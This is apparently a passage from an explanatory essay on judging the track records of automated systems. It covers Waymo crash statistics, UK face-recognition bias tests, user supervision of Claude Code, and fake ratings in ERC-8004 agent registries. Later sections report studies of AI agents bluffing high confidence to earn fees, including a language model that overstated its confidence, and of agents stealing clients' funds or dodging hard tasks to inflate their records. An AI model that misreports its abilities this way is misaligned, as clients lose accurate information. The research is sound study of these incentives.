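The counts include every crash in which a Waymo vehicle hit something or was hit, whoever was at fault, unless the vehicle was parked. Waymo counts its crashes from the reports it must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety agency. The human benchmark comes from police crash records and state estimates of the miles people drive.

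Several adjustments make the human and Waymo crash rates more comparable. Both exclude freeways, where Waymo has driven relatively little. Waymo also weights the human rates by where its own cars drive in each city. This raises the benchmark if they drive mostly in dense areas, where people crash more often. A bookkeeper comparing two agents would make the same correction for case mix. The mileage data don't allow a similar correction for time of day, even though crashes are more frequent late at night.

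Crash rates are also harder to compare because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. If two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed after 100. Waymo therefore counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. Since the average crash involves 1.8 vehicles, dividing the number of human crashes by all human miles would make people look almost twice as safe as they are.

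People also don't report every crash to the police. NHTSA estimates that 32% of crashes with injuries go unreported, so Waymo divides the human injury rate by 0.68, which raises the benchmark by 47%. This national estimate may not suit these cities, but without the correction Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%, instead of 82%. Waymo makes no correction for crashes with serious injuries or airbag deployments, which probably makes human drivers look a little safer than they are.

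The intervals around these figures depend mainly on the number of Waymo crashes. Waymo estimates that its cars had 55 fewer serious crashes than human drivers would have had, which implies about 3 crashes instead of 58. An exact 95% interval for a count of 3 runs from 0.6 to 8.8, so the reduction could be from 85% to 99%. For crashes with any injury, where Waymo had about 183 and human drivers would have had 1,024, the same calculation gives 79% to 85%. These intervals account only for chance variation and assume the human benchmark is exactly right.

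Waymo designed this comparison and has an obvious interest in the result, although it publishes the data and its methods have passed peer review. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body whose chief research officer appears on Waymo's site under "Safety Research Partners", did its own analysis of crashes from 2021 to 2024. It counted only crashes that a person would typically have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer such crashes than human drivers, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Results for individual cities were less consistent.

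| | IIHS: police-reportable crashes, 2021–2024 | Waymo: crashes with any injury, to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | −76% | −71% |
| San Francisco | −35% | −90% |
| Los Angeles | −71% | −65% |
| Austin | +4% | −84% |

IIHS had few miles from Austin, so the figure there may be due to chance. The San Francisco figure is harder to explain. Waymo's own injury rates are similar there and in Phoenix (0.67 and 0.56 per million miles), but its human benchmark is more than three times as high in San Francisco (6.71 against 1.95). An inflated benchmark would exaggerate the reduction, but San Francisco's would have to fall to about 1.0, well below that of any other city, to bring the reduction down to 35%. At least part of the difference probably arises because IIHS included crashes that only damaged property and covered an earlier period.

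IIHS's result depends on its researchers' judgement about which crashes people would report. They kept 64 of Waymo's driverless crashes. At the human drivers' rate there would have been about 200, so the two rates could be equal only if the researchers wrongly discarded about 136. They are unlikely to have made that many mistakes, but a smaller number could change the figure for one city.

IIHS's main criticism is that companies must report crashes but not the miles they drive. Only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage, so passengers can't compare its crash rate with that of other driverless taxis.

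#### What a passenger can conclude

A five-mile ride at Waymo's rate has about a one in 300,000 chance of a crash that injures anyone, compared with one in 53,000 for the average human driver. The passenger's own risk is lower, since the injured person may be a cyclist or someone in another car.

The average for human drivers also includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. A passenger choosing between Waymo and a sober taxi driver would want the taxi driver's crash rate, but Waymo knows of no public data that gives this rate for a wide range of crashes. Waymo does cite a study of insurance claims, done with the insurer Swiss Re, that tested whether newer cars explain its advantage. They explain little of it, since over 25 million miles Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models.

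Using the record to predict safety in a new city is more speculative. Waymo's injury rates range only from 0.52 to 0.86 per million miles across its five areas, which is some reason to expect a similar rate in a sixth area like them. But none of the five gets much snow. A new city's own record is also short at first. Waymo has had no serious crashes in 8.6 million miles in Atlanta, which it presents as a 100% reduction. Human drivers would have had about two over that distance, and a system no safer than they are would still have had a 15% chance of having none.

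Very rare disasters are even harder to assess. Waymo doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths because it hasn't driven enough miles to detect a difference. If its software had a fault that caused a crash with several deaths once every billion miles on average, there would be a 76% chance that the fault would not have shown up in 271 million miles.

The record also pools every version of the software, although recent versions count for more because Waymo now drives many more miles. Waymo uses separate safety checks to judge a new version before its release. It also changes the methods behind the record from time to time and lists the changes in release notes (e.g. Waymo, 2025), so a percentage from an old edition may not be comparable with one from a new edition.

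### Face recognition that works less well for some people

Waymo breaks its record down by city and type of crash, but for some systems the most important differences are between groups of people. The American standards agency NIST began testing face recognition for such differences in 2019, as Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* reports. In December 2025, the British government published similar tests of software that police use or plan to use.

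British police can submit a photograph of an unknown person, perhaps from a security camera, and search for the face among the images in the Police National Database. The software gives each stored face a similarity score and lists those above a threshold as candidates for officers to review. It can list a candidate who is a different person, which is called a false match, or fail to find a person who is in the database, which is called a false non-match.

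The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes the test of Cognitec's FaceVACS-DBScan ID 5.5, the software used for these searches. The laboratory used photographs of 401 volunteers, mostly actors and police cadets, to search about 180,000 custody photographs, divided equally between Asian, Black and White men and women. The database also contained another picture of the volunteer in 3,513 searches, but not in the other 3,914, where any candidate returned was therefore a false match.

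When the volunteer was in the database, the software ranked the right picture first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches, or 99.9%. The laboratory applied no threshold in this part of the test. Without one, the software also offers candidates when the person isn't in the database, and all of them are wrong. The 99.9% doesn't measure what happens in those searches.

The next table shows how the results change with the threshold. The last five columns give the share of searches that produced a false match when the person was not in the database.

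| Threshold | People in the database found | All | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

At a match threshold of 0.80, about 98% of all face recognition searches had the right outcome. But one in ten searches with a photograph of a Black woman who wasn't in the database produced a false match, compared with one in 250 for Black men and about one in 2,500 for White people. A breakdown by ethnicity alone would still have understated the false match rate for Black women, because it averages them with Black men.

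Lowering the threshold from 0.80 to 0.70 widens the gap between the rates for Black and White people from 5 percentage points to 39, but reduces the ratio between them from over 100 to about 4. The ratio at 0.80 is very unreliable because the White rate of 0.04% comes from roughly one false match. The rate for Black women is also imprecise, as it rests on 60 volunteers and the laboratory's standard error implies an interval of about 5% to 15%.

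False non-matches follow a different pattern. At a threshold of 0.90, the software falsely matches nobody, but it finds 98% of the Asian people, 91% of the White people and 87% of the Black people who are in the database. Asian people therefore have more false matches than White people at one setting and fewer false non-matches at another, so there is no single answer to which group the software works best for.

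A false match harms the person wrongly placed on the candidate list, who may become a suspect, rather than the person in the submitted photograph. Most candidates belong to the same group as the person in the photograph, so the effect on each group also depends on whose photographs the police submit. The laboratory recalculated the results with each group's share of the photographs set to its share of recent arrests. At a threshold of 0.70, Black women then made up 9% of the false top candidates, down from 37% when all groups were equally common. That was still far above their share of those arrests, about 1%. The real database isn't equally divided between groups either, which would change these shares again.

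The test also left out the officers who review the candidates, so it can't show how many false matches they would reject or how many innocent people they would investigate. That would require records of actual searches and their outcomes. The Information Commissioner's Office's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) gives some idea of how hard such information can be to obtain. The office, which is Britain's data protection regulator, had been in regular contact with the Home Office and the police, but nobody had told it about the bias until the week before.

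The Home Office has since bought a different algorithm with "no statistically significant bias", according to Eastern Eye's *Home Office admits tech bias as facial recognition checks fail minorities*. The new algorithm may well be an improvement, but that phrase doesn't rule out differences in error rates between groups. At a threshold of 0.85, the old software produced false matches for 1.2% of searches with Black women's photographs and none for White people's, yet the laboratory considered these differences too small to be statistically significant in a test of this size. In a national system that runs thousands of searches, a difference of about one percentage point could still affect many people.

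Cognitec released version 5.5 in 2020 and has updated the software several times since, so the figures apply to the version the police were using rather than the one the company now sells.

### How experienced users supervise a coding agent

Users of an AI agent often can't see a public record of its mistakes, but the developer can observe how closely they supervise it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines this for Claude Code, a programming agent that edits files and runs commands. At the time, Claude Code asked for permission before each action unless the user turned on automatic approval. New users turned on automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and people who had used Claude Code at least 750 times did so in over 40%.

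Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% among people with around ten sessions. A turn is everything the agent does between two messages from the user. The longest turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, although the median stayed at about 45 seconds.

Anthropic thinks that people gradually come to trust the agent, stop reviewing each step and intervene only when necessary. This would be a sensible way to supervise an agent that is usually right. But whether users rely on the agent appropriately depends on whether they stop it when it is wrong, and rates of approval and interruption don't measure this. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 turns, 50 of which go wrong, and the user interrupts 90. Her interruption rate is 9% whether she catches 45 of the bad turns or, by interrupting at random,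 only 4 or 5.

One would also expect some increase in interruptions from the change in settings. Someone who approves each action can refuse the ones she dislikes before they happen, but after she turns on automatic approval, she has to interrupt instead. She may be intervening less often overall, even though her interruption rate has risen.

Automatic approval may have increased because of which users stayed, not because anyone learned anything. Suppose that 20 of 100 new users approve everything from the start and nobody changes. If 50 of the other 80 give up the product, the share among those who remain is 20 out of 50, a rise from 20% to 40%, which is roughly the observed increase. Anthropic's data on approval cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by the time of the study, published five months later, had averaged about five a day. Such heavy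 users probably differ from other people in many ways. Anthropic also acknowledges that some users may have changed the default simply because they preferred more independence.

Some users may also get tired of checking. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve nearly all the permission requests they see. In its experiment with paid testers, only about one in seven refused a clearly dangerous command, and the testers did worse after many earlier requests. Anthropic published these results to justify replacing most requests with an automatic check. The testers also worked on someone else's project, so they had nothing to lose from a mistake. Still, if people approve requests out of habit, the number they approve is poor evidence of how reliable they think the agent is.

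The evidence about people who know the subject of the task is somewhat better than the evidence about people who have used the agent a lot. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyses about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. The agent typically took 5 actions in response to a novice's instruction and 12 in response to an expert's. Around 30% of experts' sessions ended in success backed by evidence such as passing tests, compared with 15% of novices' sessions. This fits the idea that people who can judge the work also know how much of it to hand over.

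But much of the difference in actions came from the kind of work. Among similar tasks and users, each step up the five-point expertise scale added about 9% to the number of actions, or 41% from bottom to top. A language model rated both the user's expertise and the session's success from the same transcript, so sounding competent may have raised both ratings. Anthropic didn't observe whether anyone later used the code or had to throw it away.

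A more direct test would compare the work users let through with the work they stopped. The bookkeeper could ask an accountant to check 50 entries she let the agent post and 50 she interrupted, without saying which were which. If the agent was wrong on 4% of the first group and 40% of the second, she is good at noticing when to step in. If the error rates were the same, her interruptions are no better than chance, however long she has been using the agent.

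## Public reputation records for AI agents

A bookkeeper who comes across an agent from an unknown seller would want to know how it did for other people. On a shopping site, she could read reviews, which the site's owner polices to some extent. But agents have begun to deal with strangers on the open internet, sometimes hiring one another without asking a person. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, that no central authority governs these dealings. Several projects therefore try to build a public record of agents' past work that doesn't depend on any one company.

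### How a shared record is meant to work

With a public reputation record, an agent keeps the same identity across jobs, and each client posts a rating under that identity when the job is done. Software combines the ratings into a score, which the next client uses to decide whether the agent is likely to meet her delegation threshold.

ERC-8004 is a standard for keeping public reputation records for AI agents on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together. It launched on the Ethereum blockchain on 29 January 2026 and soon afterwards on BNB Smart Chain and Base. The standard defines three public lists, called registries. The Identity Registry gives each agent a number and a link to a file describing what the agent does and how to reach it. The Reputation Registry holds clients' ratings of agents. Each rating is a number with up to two labels that name what it measures,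 such as "uptime". A client can withdraw a rating, but the rating stays visible and is marked as withdrawn. The Validation Registry is for independent checks of an agent's work, but by mid-May 2026 nobody had launched it on any of the three blockchains.

Anyone can rate an agent except its owner and the accounts that the owner has authorised to run it. Software that reads the registry specifies whose ratings and which labels to count and gets back their average, so there is no official score. The standard includes a warning that counting everyone's ratings invites fakes, and it leaves judging reviewers to separate services.

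The agent's identity is a token that its owner can sell, and the ratings stay with the token. The owner can also change the file the token links to. A good record could therefore end up attached to a new owner and different software, and someone checking it would be reading about an agent that no longer exists.

### An audit of the ratings

Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected every registration and rating on the three blockchains up to 13 May 2026. They found 173,473 registered agents and 155,300 ratings.

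| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Agents with at least one rating | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
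| Rated agents with no ratings left after removing these | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of posting one rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Most registrations are placeholders. On Ethereum, 53% of agents don't even link to a file. Only about a fifth of all registered agents have been rated, and those have few ratings, with averages ranging from 2.0 per agent on Ethereum to 6.8 on BNB Smart Chain.

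The numbers in the ratings don't share a scale. Under the label "review" on Ethereum, some clients seem to have used a scale of 0 to 5 and others a scale of 0 to 100. The median is 4, which could be close to the best possible rating or close to the worst. On Base, ratings labelled "revenues" average about 1,640, because they record sums of money, while all 2,946 ratings labelled "trade" are zero. An average over all labels is therefore meaningless. Using only one label avoids mixing money with opinions, but it doesn't fix the apparent mix of scales within "review".

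A single rating can also change an average as much as its author likes. If an agent has n ratings that average m, one further rating of

(n + 1)t − nm

moves the average to t. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9. One rating of about −155,000 would bring that down to zero, and the registry would accept it.

Software can prevent this by ignoring numbers outside the range from 0 to 100. Someone who wants to raise the average to t can then post ratings of 100, and needs

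k = n(t − m) / (100 − t)

of them, rounded up. An agent with 20 ratings that average 80 needs 20 perfect ones to reach 90, which would cost about five cents on Base. The typical agent has so few ratings that it needs only one.

Xiong and colleagues compare this cost with what agents earn. On Base, agents with traceable payments had received a median total of $0.70, about 259 times the cost of a rating but still not much of a motive for fraud. The mean was $16.74, so a few agents had more to gain, and some owners may be building up scores in the hope of later business. The audit does not establish whether anyone has lost money by trusting a false score.

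Depending on the blockchain, between 98.7% and 100% of ratings include neither proof of payment nor a link to a task that would show the reviewer used the agent. On Base, only 6.2% of reviewers had ever sent the type of payment that agents there normally receive. The others may still have dealt with the agents they rated, by using a free service or paying in another way. A rating for "reachable" requires only an automated check that the agent responds. But a client reading the registry can't distinguish reviewers who dealt with an agent in these ways from people who made their ratings up.

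### How certain the fake reviewers are

In a Sybil attack, one person runs many identities that look independent. A new blockchain wallet needs some currency to pay for posting a rating, so to detect these attacks, Xiong and colleagues traced who had first sent money to each reviewer's wallet, who had first funded that sender, and so on. They flagged reviewers whose money led back to the same source, including sources that had funded wallets on different blockchains.

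A shared source of money is good evidence that wallets are connected, but it doesn't prove that one person wrote all their ratings. A cryptocurrency exchange may pay thousands of unrelated customers from a single wallet, and a company that promotes agents may give new users their first few cents. A monitoring service might also check whether agents respond and post honest ratings from twenty wallets of its own, so even coordinated ratings aren't necessarily false.

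The behaviour of the largest groups makes an innocent explanation harder to believe. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 reviewers with the same funder posted 21,863 ratings of 312 agents, about three-quarters of all ratings on that blockchain. They gave a score of 70 in 73% of their ratings and posted 6,295 ratings in their busiest 24 hours. On Ethereum, nine linked reviewers posted 90 ratings of three agents, and 89% were perfect scores.

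On Base, one operator used a smart contract, a program that runs on the blockchain, to fund 80 wallets. Each wallet gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the wallets were never used again. The main test ignores smart contracts as funders, so it would probably have missed this group. It could also miss wallets that were each funded from a different source. The flagged share may be too high because of exchanges or too low because of careful cheats, and the patterns in a few large groups can't show which error is bigger.

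The effect on scores also suggests that not every flagged reviewer was advertising an agent. Among agents that had both flagged and other ratings, the flagged ratings raised the typical score by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain. Some of the reviewers may have wanted to create the appearance of activity, for which a score of 70 works as well as 100.

On Ethereum, the problem is worst among the agents that someone might hire. Flagged reviewers had rated 26% of all rated agents there, but 81% of the rated agents with a valid file and a declared service. Among agents in this second group that also had ratings from other reviewers, removing the flagged reviewers' ratings lowered the typical score by 16 points.

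A defender of ERC-8004 could fairly object that the audit averages everyone's ratings, a use the standard warns against. Xiong and colleagues reply that the services meant to judge reviewers don't yet exist in the form the standard envisages. Some projects, such as Helixa on Base, calculate their own scores, but these help only the people who use them. I think the reply is right about the present. The audit shows that the bookkeeper can't currently use the registry to decide whom to hire, but it doesn't rule out that some filter could extract useful information from it.

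### Real ratings and selected tasks

Even if all the ratings came from real clients who measured the same thing, the record could still mislead, because an agent or its owner has some control over what goes into it.

The easiest way for an agent to raise its success rate is to turn down difficult work. Agent A from the earlier comparison, which succeeded at 95% of easy tasks and 50% of hard ones, would have an overall rate of 72.5% if it accepted equal numbers of each, but 91% if it accepted ten easy tasks for every hard one. Declining work it would probably get wrong even helps its clients, because they can take the work elsewhere. But although the 91% is accurate, it would mislead the bookkeeper if she read it as the agent's chance of success on her own hard task.

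A list of the tasks an agent declined would help someone decide how far to rely on it. But ERC-8004 collects feedback on agents from clients, and a client the agent turned away has no result to rate.

### Starting again under a new name

An agent's owner can also abandon a bad record. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) examines when this makes dishonesty profitable. In the paper's model, an agent can work honestly for a fee, or it can steal part of the money clients have entrusted to it and continue with a damaged record or a new identity. A better and longer record attracts more business, so the agent has more future fees to lose if it cheats, but also more money to steal.

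In their numerical example, the agent earns a fee of 6% of the business it handles and can steal 70% of that business. Suppose it handles $1,000 a month and values each month's income at 95% of the previous month's. Ignoring the cost of doing the work, its honest income of $60 a month is worth 60/(1 − 0.95) = $1,200 in total. Stealing gives it $700 immediately, and its later income depends on how soon strangers trust its new name.

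| Business a new name attracts each month | Value of stealing now and every month afterwards | Value of staying honest |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | $833 | $1,200 |
| $100 | $2,030 | $1,200 |

This is the simplest version of their model, in which a record changes very slowly, and it leaves out the cost of setting up the new name. If the agent were less patient, valuing each month at 90% of the one before, honest work would be worth only $600. Stealing would then pay more, even if the agent never worked again. A better reputation would strengthen the incentive to steal, because the $700 from stealing and the $600 from honest work would both grow in proportion to the agent's business, widening the gap between them.

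Gatta and colleagues show that, in their model, an established agent has more reason to cheat if it can keep its old name with a lower score than if it has to start again, because the old name's long history still attracts clients. The ability to change names is therefore not what makes cheating attractive. New identities that are easy to create are a problem when clients give a newcomer substantial work before it has earned their trust. But if no clients do that, an honest newcomer can't get started either.

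### When an agent describes its own chances

A client can also ask an agent how likely it is to succeed at her particular task. The Confidence Game, the model by Arghal and colleagues that produced the delegation threshold, examines whether she can believe the answer. In the model, the agent knows whether a task is easy or hard for it and reports high or low confidence. It earns its fee whenever the client delegates, even if it then fails. Some agents always tell the truth, and the others make whichever report earns them more in fees over two rounds. The client doesn't know whether the agent is always truthful or how able it is.

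Arghal and colleagues prove that honest reporting by the fee-seeking agents is not an equilibrium in this game, meaning that an agent could gain by bluffing while everyone else carried on as before. Suppose that an agent succeeds at 90% of easy tasks and 30% of hard ones, and that the client delegates only when it reports high confidence. If she believed that all agents were honest, she would assume that any failure after a high report was one of the 10% of easy tasks that the agent fails. An agent could then claim high confidence on a hard task, collect the fee, fail, and lose none of her trust. Since there would be no penalty for bluffing, fee-seeking agents would bluff, and her belief that they were honest would be wrong.

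A sensible client therefore allows for some bluffing, in which case failures do count against the agent. Suppose that half of all tasks are easy, half of all agents are honest, and the rest always claim high confidence. A claim of high confidence by itself lowers the chance that the agent is honest from 50% to 33%, because honest agents make such claims only half as often as the others. That chance falls to 11% if the agent then fails and rises to 43% if it succeeds.

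The threat of losing trust restrains only some agents. When a client delegates only after high reports, an agent that would lose its next job after one failure bluffs on only some of its hard tasks, provided it cares enough about the future. An agent whose reputation would survive a failure bluffs on all of them, so here, too, a good reputation can lead to worse behaviour.

The client sees results only for tasks she delegates, so an agent has one reason to admit that a task is hard, which is to keep a likely failure off its record. An agent may occasionally even benefit from reporting low confidence on an easy task, but only if clients believe that honest agents are a minority. Sharing records among clients doesn't make the records complete. Arghal and colleagues note that their single client could equally be many anonymous users who all see the same public information, which would still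 cover only delegated tasks.

The proof covers two rounds, two levels of confidence and a fee that doesn't depend on success, so it doesn't show that every commercial agent will exaggerate. The experiment with a language model gives some reason to worry. The model claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail, compared with 98% of those it had been told it would probably complete. It bluffed less than the theory predicts, apparently because it underestimated how readily the client would delegate.

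In a second test, the model answered real mathematics questions and estimated its chances of being right. Outside the game, its average confidence was 82% and its accuracy 73%. Inside the game, the gap between the two roughly doubled to 19 percentage points. When the model reported at least 90% confidence, it was right 87% of the time outside the game and 74% inside it. However, the researchers had described the fee to the model, and an agent whose instructions don't mention money might be more candid.

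Arghal and colleagues also calculated that, because of the bluffing in the first test, a client who believed every report would lose 68% of what she could have gained by delegating to honest agents. Knowing exactly how often the model bluffs would recover less than a third of that loss, because she still couldn't tell hard tasks from easy ones when the agent says "high" about most of its hard tasks as well as its easy ones. The calculation assumes a client who reasons perfectly, so real people might lose more.

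### Repairs to the record

Xiong and colleagues propose, but did not build or test, several changes to ERC-8004. The registry would hide agents that don't work, use a fixed scale for each label, and replace the average with a method that limits any one reviewer's influence, such as the median. Reviewers would also be asked for evidence of a real job, influential ratings would be more expensive to give, and reviewers funded by the same source would count as one.

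Standardizing the rating scales is probably the easiest change to defend, since nobody benefits from confusing a 4 out of 5 with a 4 out of 100. Using the median rating would stop a single absurd rating from ruining an agent's score, but it would offer little protection to agents with few ratings. A cheat can control the median by posting more ratings than everyone else combined. For an agent on Base with four honest ratings, that takes five fake ones, which cost just over one cent in total.

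Counting all reviewers with the same funder as one reviewer would have greatly reduced the influence of the group that wrote three-quarters of the ratings on BNB Smart Chain. Once people know the rule, though, they can get around it by paying a little more to fund their wallets separately. The rule could also count many honest reviewers as one because they happen to use the same exchange.

#### Proof that a job took place

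Requiring proof of payment would remove reviewers who have never paid for anything, but a seller could still hire its own agent through a second wallet and leave a perfect rating. Because the seller is paying itself, the fake review costs only the transaction charges. A platform could deter this better by also keeping a meaningful commission on each job, but honest clients would pay the commission too.

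The proof also has to show which agent did the work. ERC-8004 already lets reviewers attach a payment reference, and Xiong and colleagues found 669 ratings on Base with a reference they could look up. In 668 of these, the payment was real but had gone to a shared account that holds clients' money until a job is finished, so it didn't identify the agent the client had hired.

#### Separate records for each kind of work

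*AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes keeping a separate record for each kind of task and giving more weight to results that were checked thoroughly. In its example, two agents compete for a security audit of a program that controls $10 million. The first has completed 500 debugging tasks with a 92% success rate according to automated tests, and ten security audits that only a scanner checked. The second has completed 50 debugging tasks with an 88% success rate, and 30 security audits with an 85% success rate according to expert reviewers. An overall score would favour the first agent. Under the proposed scheme, the client ignores the debugging records and chooses the second.

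Keeping separate records for each type of task solves part of the task-selection problem, because an agent can't use easy debugging to look good at security. It can still choose the easiest security audits. Separate records also contain fewer cases. A success rate of 85% on 30 audits has a 95% Wilson interval from about 68% to 94%, and an agent with only two ratings has too few to split usefully. Chishti and colleagues don't report a test of their scheme. They list the treatment of newcomers, and collusion between agents and the people who check their work, among the remaining problems.

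#### Independent validation

A check by someone other than the client would be more useful than a client's rating, since the client may not notice a mistake. Under ERC-8004, a validator can repeat the work, putting down a deposit that it loses if its verdict turns out to be wrong. Special hardware or a cryptographic proof can also confirm that a particular program ran as promised, but not that it booked a storage shed correctly. Xiong and colleagues had no validation results to study because the Validation Registry was not yet in use.

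How well validation works depends on the task. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, observe that a client need not trust an agent much if she can easily verify the result, as with a mathematical proof. Open-ended research requires either a trusted agent or a lot of supervision. A reputation record matters most for tasks like open-ended research, but validators will also find it hardest to produce one for them. Reconciling invoices probably falls in between, because software can check that the totals agree but not that every expense is in the right category.

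#### Lasting identity and deposits

A marketplace can make bad records harder to escape by verifying who owns each agent and banning owners who cheat. Gatta and colleagues mention identity checks, exclusion and legal liability as reasons reputation works better on ordinary platforms than among anonymous agents. However, whichever organisation runs the checks takes on the central role that ERC-8004 was designed to avoid.

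Another option is a deposit that the agent loses if it cheats. In the earlier example, where the agent can earn a 6% fee or steal 70%, a deposit worth 64% of the business would remove the immediate gain from stealing, ignoring the cost of tying up the money. A smaller deposit may be enough for an agent that expects to earn fees for a long time. In the version of the model that can be solved exactly, raising the deposit never makes stealing worthwhile where it wasn't before, as long as honest work still covers the cost of the deposit. In computer solutions of the full model, larger deposits generally reduce the range of situations in which cheating is profitable. These results test the logic of using deposits, but they don't show how agents or their owners behave in a real market.

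A penalty for failure could also discourage false confidence. In the example with 30% success on hard tasks, an agent paid only when it succeeds would still have reason to accept them, because a 30% chance of the fee is better than nothing. If each failure also cost it half the fee, it would lose an average of 5% of the fee on each hard task (0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 0.5 = −0.05) but still earn well on easy ones. This calculation considers only a single job and assumes that someone can establish whether the agent failed. An honest agent could also lose money if clients reported false failures to avoid paying.

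One of the standard's safeguards already lets the bookkeeper choose whose ratings to count. If she counted only those from her accountant and a few building firms she knows, a thousand invented reviewers would not affect the score. But rated agents have an average of two to seven ratings each, so probably none of the people she trusts would have rated the agent she was considering, though she could still telephone them to ask about it.

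## What users ask for and what developers must disclose

If nobody the bookkeeper trusts has used the agent, she can ask its developer for a track record. Interviews give some idea of what people in her position want to know. Lawmakers in Europe and the United States have required some developers to publish performance figures, but those requirements don't cover an agent that only reconciles invoices.

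### Questions people ask before they rely on a system

Cai, Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Hello AI*, interviewed 21 pathologists before, during and after showing them an AI system's predictions about prostate cancer. Besides the reasons for each prediction, the pathologists wanted to know the system's strengths and weaknesses, what its developers had designed it to optimise, and how strict it was in borderline cases. They wanted this information before using the system, and compared it to what they know about colleagues they ask for a second opinion.

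A success rate counts all mistakes equally, so it doesn't show how strict a system is. An agent that books doubtful purchases as assets makes this year's profit look too high, and one that books them as expenses makes it look too low. The bookkeeper can watch for either error if she knows which one to expect.

In *Improving Health Professionals' Onboarding with AI and XAI*, Lee, Choo and Thilarajah (2024) interviewed 12 health professionals and 4 students about a system that assesses stroke patients' rehabilitation. Besides the usual performance figures, participants asked for benchmarks to compare them with, information about the practical benefits of using the system, and a chance to try it.

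*Questioning the AI* (Liao, Gruen and Miller, 2020) lists questions that users might ask about an AI system. The performance questions cover how accurate the system is, how often it makes mistakes, when it is likely to be right or wrong, what kinds of mistakes it makes, and whether it is good enough for a given purpose. An overall success rate is enough to answer only the first two. To know when the system is likely to be wrong, users need a breakdown by group or the system's accuracy on similar inputs. The developer can't answer the last question alone, because the answer depends on the user's delegation threshold.

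Liao and colleagues based the bank on the explanations that existing algorithms can give. They then extended it through discussions with 20 designers of AI products, who drew on their experience of users' needs. *Identifying Explanation Needs of End-users* (2023) found only a few studies that had used the bank to investigate users' needs directly. *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences* (2021) describes interviews with nine doctors and research nurses about a system that predicts medical complications. The questions it gives as examples include four about why the system made a prediction. The interviewers also asked what a good answer would look like. This is useful because a person who asks "how accurate is it?" may want to know whether it is more accurate than she is.

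Interviews can show what people ask for, and they sometimes reveal needs that a developer has overlooked. In *Onboarding Materials as Cross-functional Boundary Objects for Developing AI Assistants*, Cai's team reports that writing an introduction to its pathology assistant changed its understanding of what users needed. But interviews don't test whether the information improves people's decisions. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, most of the people who preferred feature explanations had been more accurate when shown similar cases. To find out whether the pathologists were asking for the right things, researchers would have to give the information to only some of them and compare their diagnoses.

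The systems in these interviews only predicted or advised. Someone handing work to an agent has further questions, such as which actions it takes without asking and whether she can stop it halfway.

### Model cards, facts labels and system cards

A model card is a short document that accompanies a trained model. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues proposed the format in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). They wanted each card to give the model's intended uses, the data used to train and test it, the measures and thresholds the testers chose, and how uncertain the results are, with results broken down by group and by combinations of groups. One sample card describes a model that detects smiles in photographs. Among the faces it labelled as smiling, the share of mistakes was much higher for older men than for other groups. Separate figures for men and for older people could have hidden this.

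Sendak, Gao and colleagues (2020), in *Presenting machine learning model information to clinical end users with model facts labels*, reduced the idea to a single page for doctors and nurses. The Model Facts label covers how and when to use a model and when not to. Their example, for a sepsis model, includes how common sepsis was among the patients in each test. This affects the share of alerts that are right, as it did at MetroHealth. If a model catches a share s of sepsis cases, correctly stays silent for a share c of other patients, and a share π of all patients have sepsis, the share of its alerts that are right is

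sπ / (sπ + (1 − c)(1 − π)).

If a model flags 60% of patients with sepsis and wrongly flags 10% of those without it, 28% of its alerts are right in a hospital where 6% of patients have sepsis, but only 11% are right where 2% have it. A nurse in the second hospital who had read only the 28% figure would expect far too many of her alerts to be right. Sendak and colleagues proposed the label without testing whether it improved anyone's decisions.

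The largest AI companies now publish system cards, but these mostly address other questions. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes the system card for ChatGPT Agent, which can use websites on a person's behalf. The card covers hallucinations (false statements presented as fact), fairness, attempts to get round the agent's restrictions, and whether the agent could help someone carry out cyberattacks or make dangerous weapons. This information is important for deciding whether to release an agent, but the bookkeeper could not learn from it how often the agent puts an expense in the wrong month.

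### What the makers of agents publish

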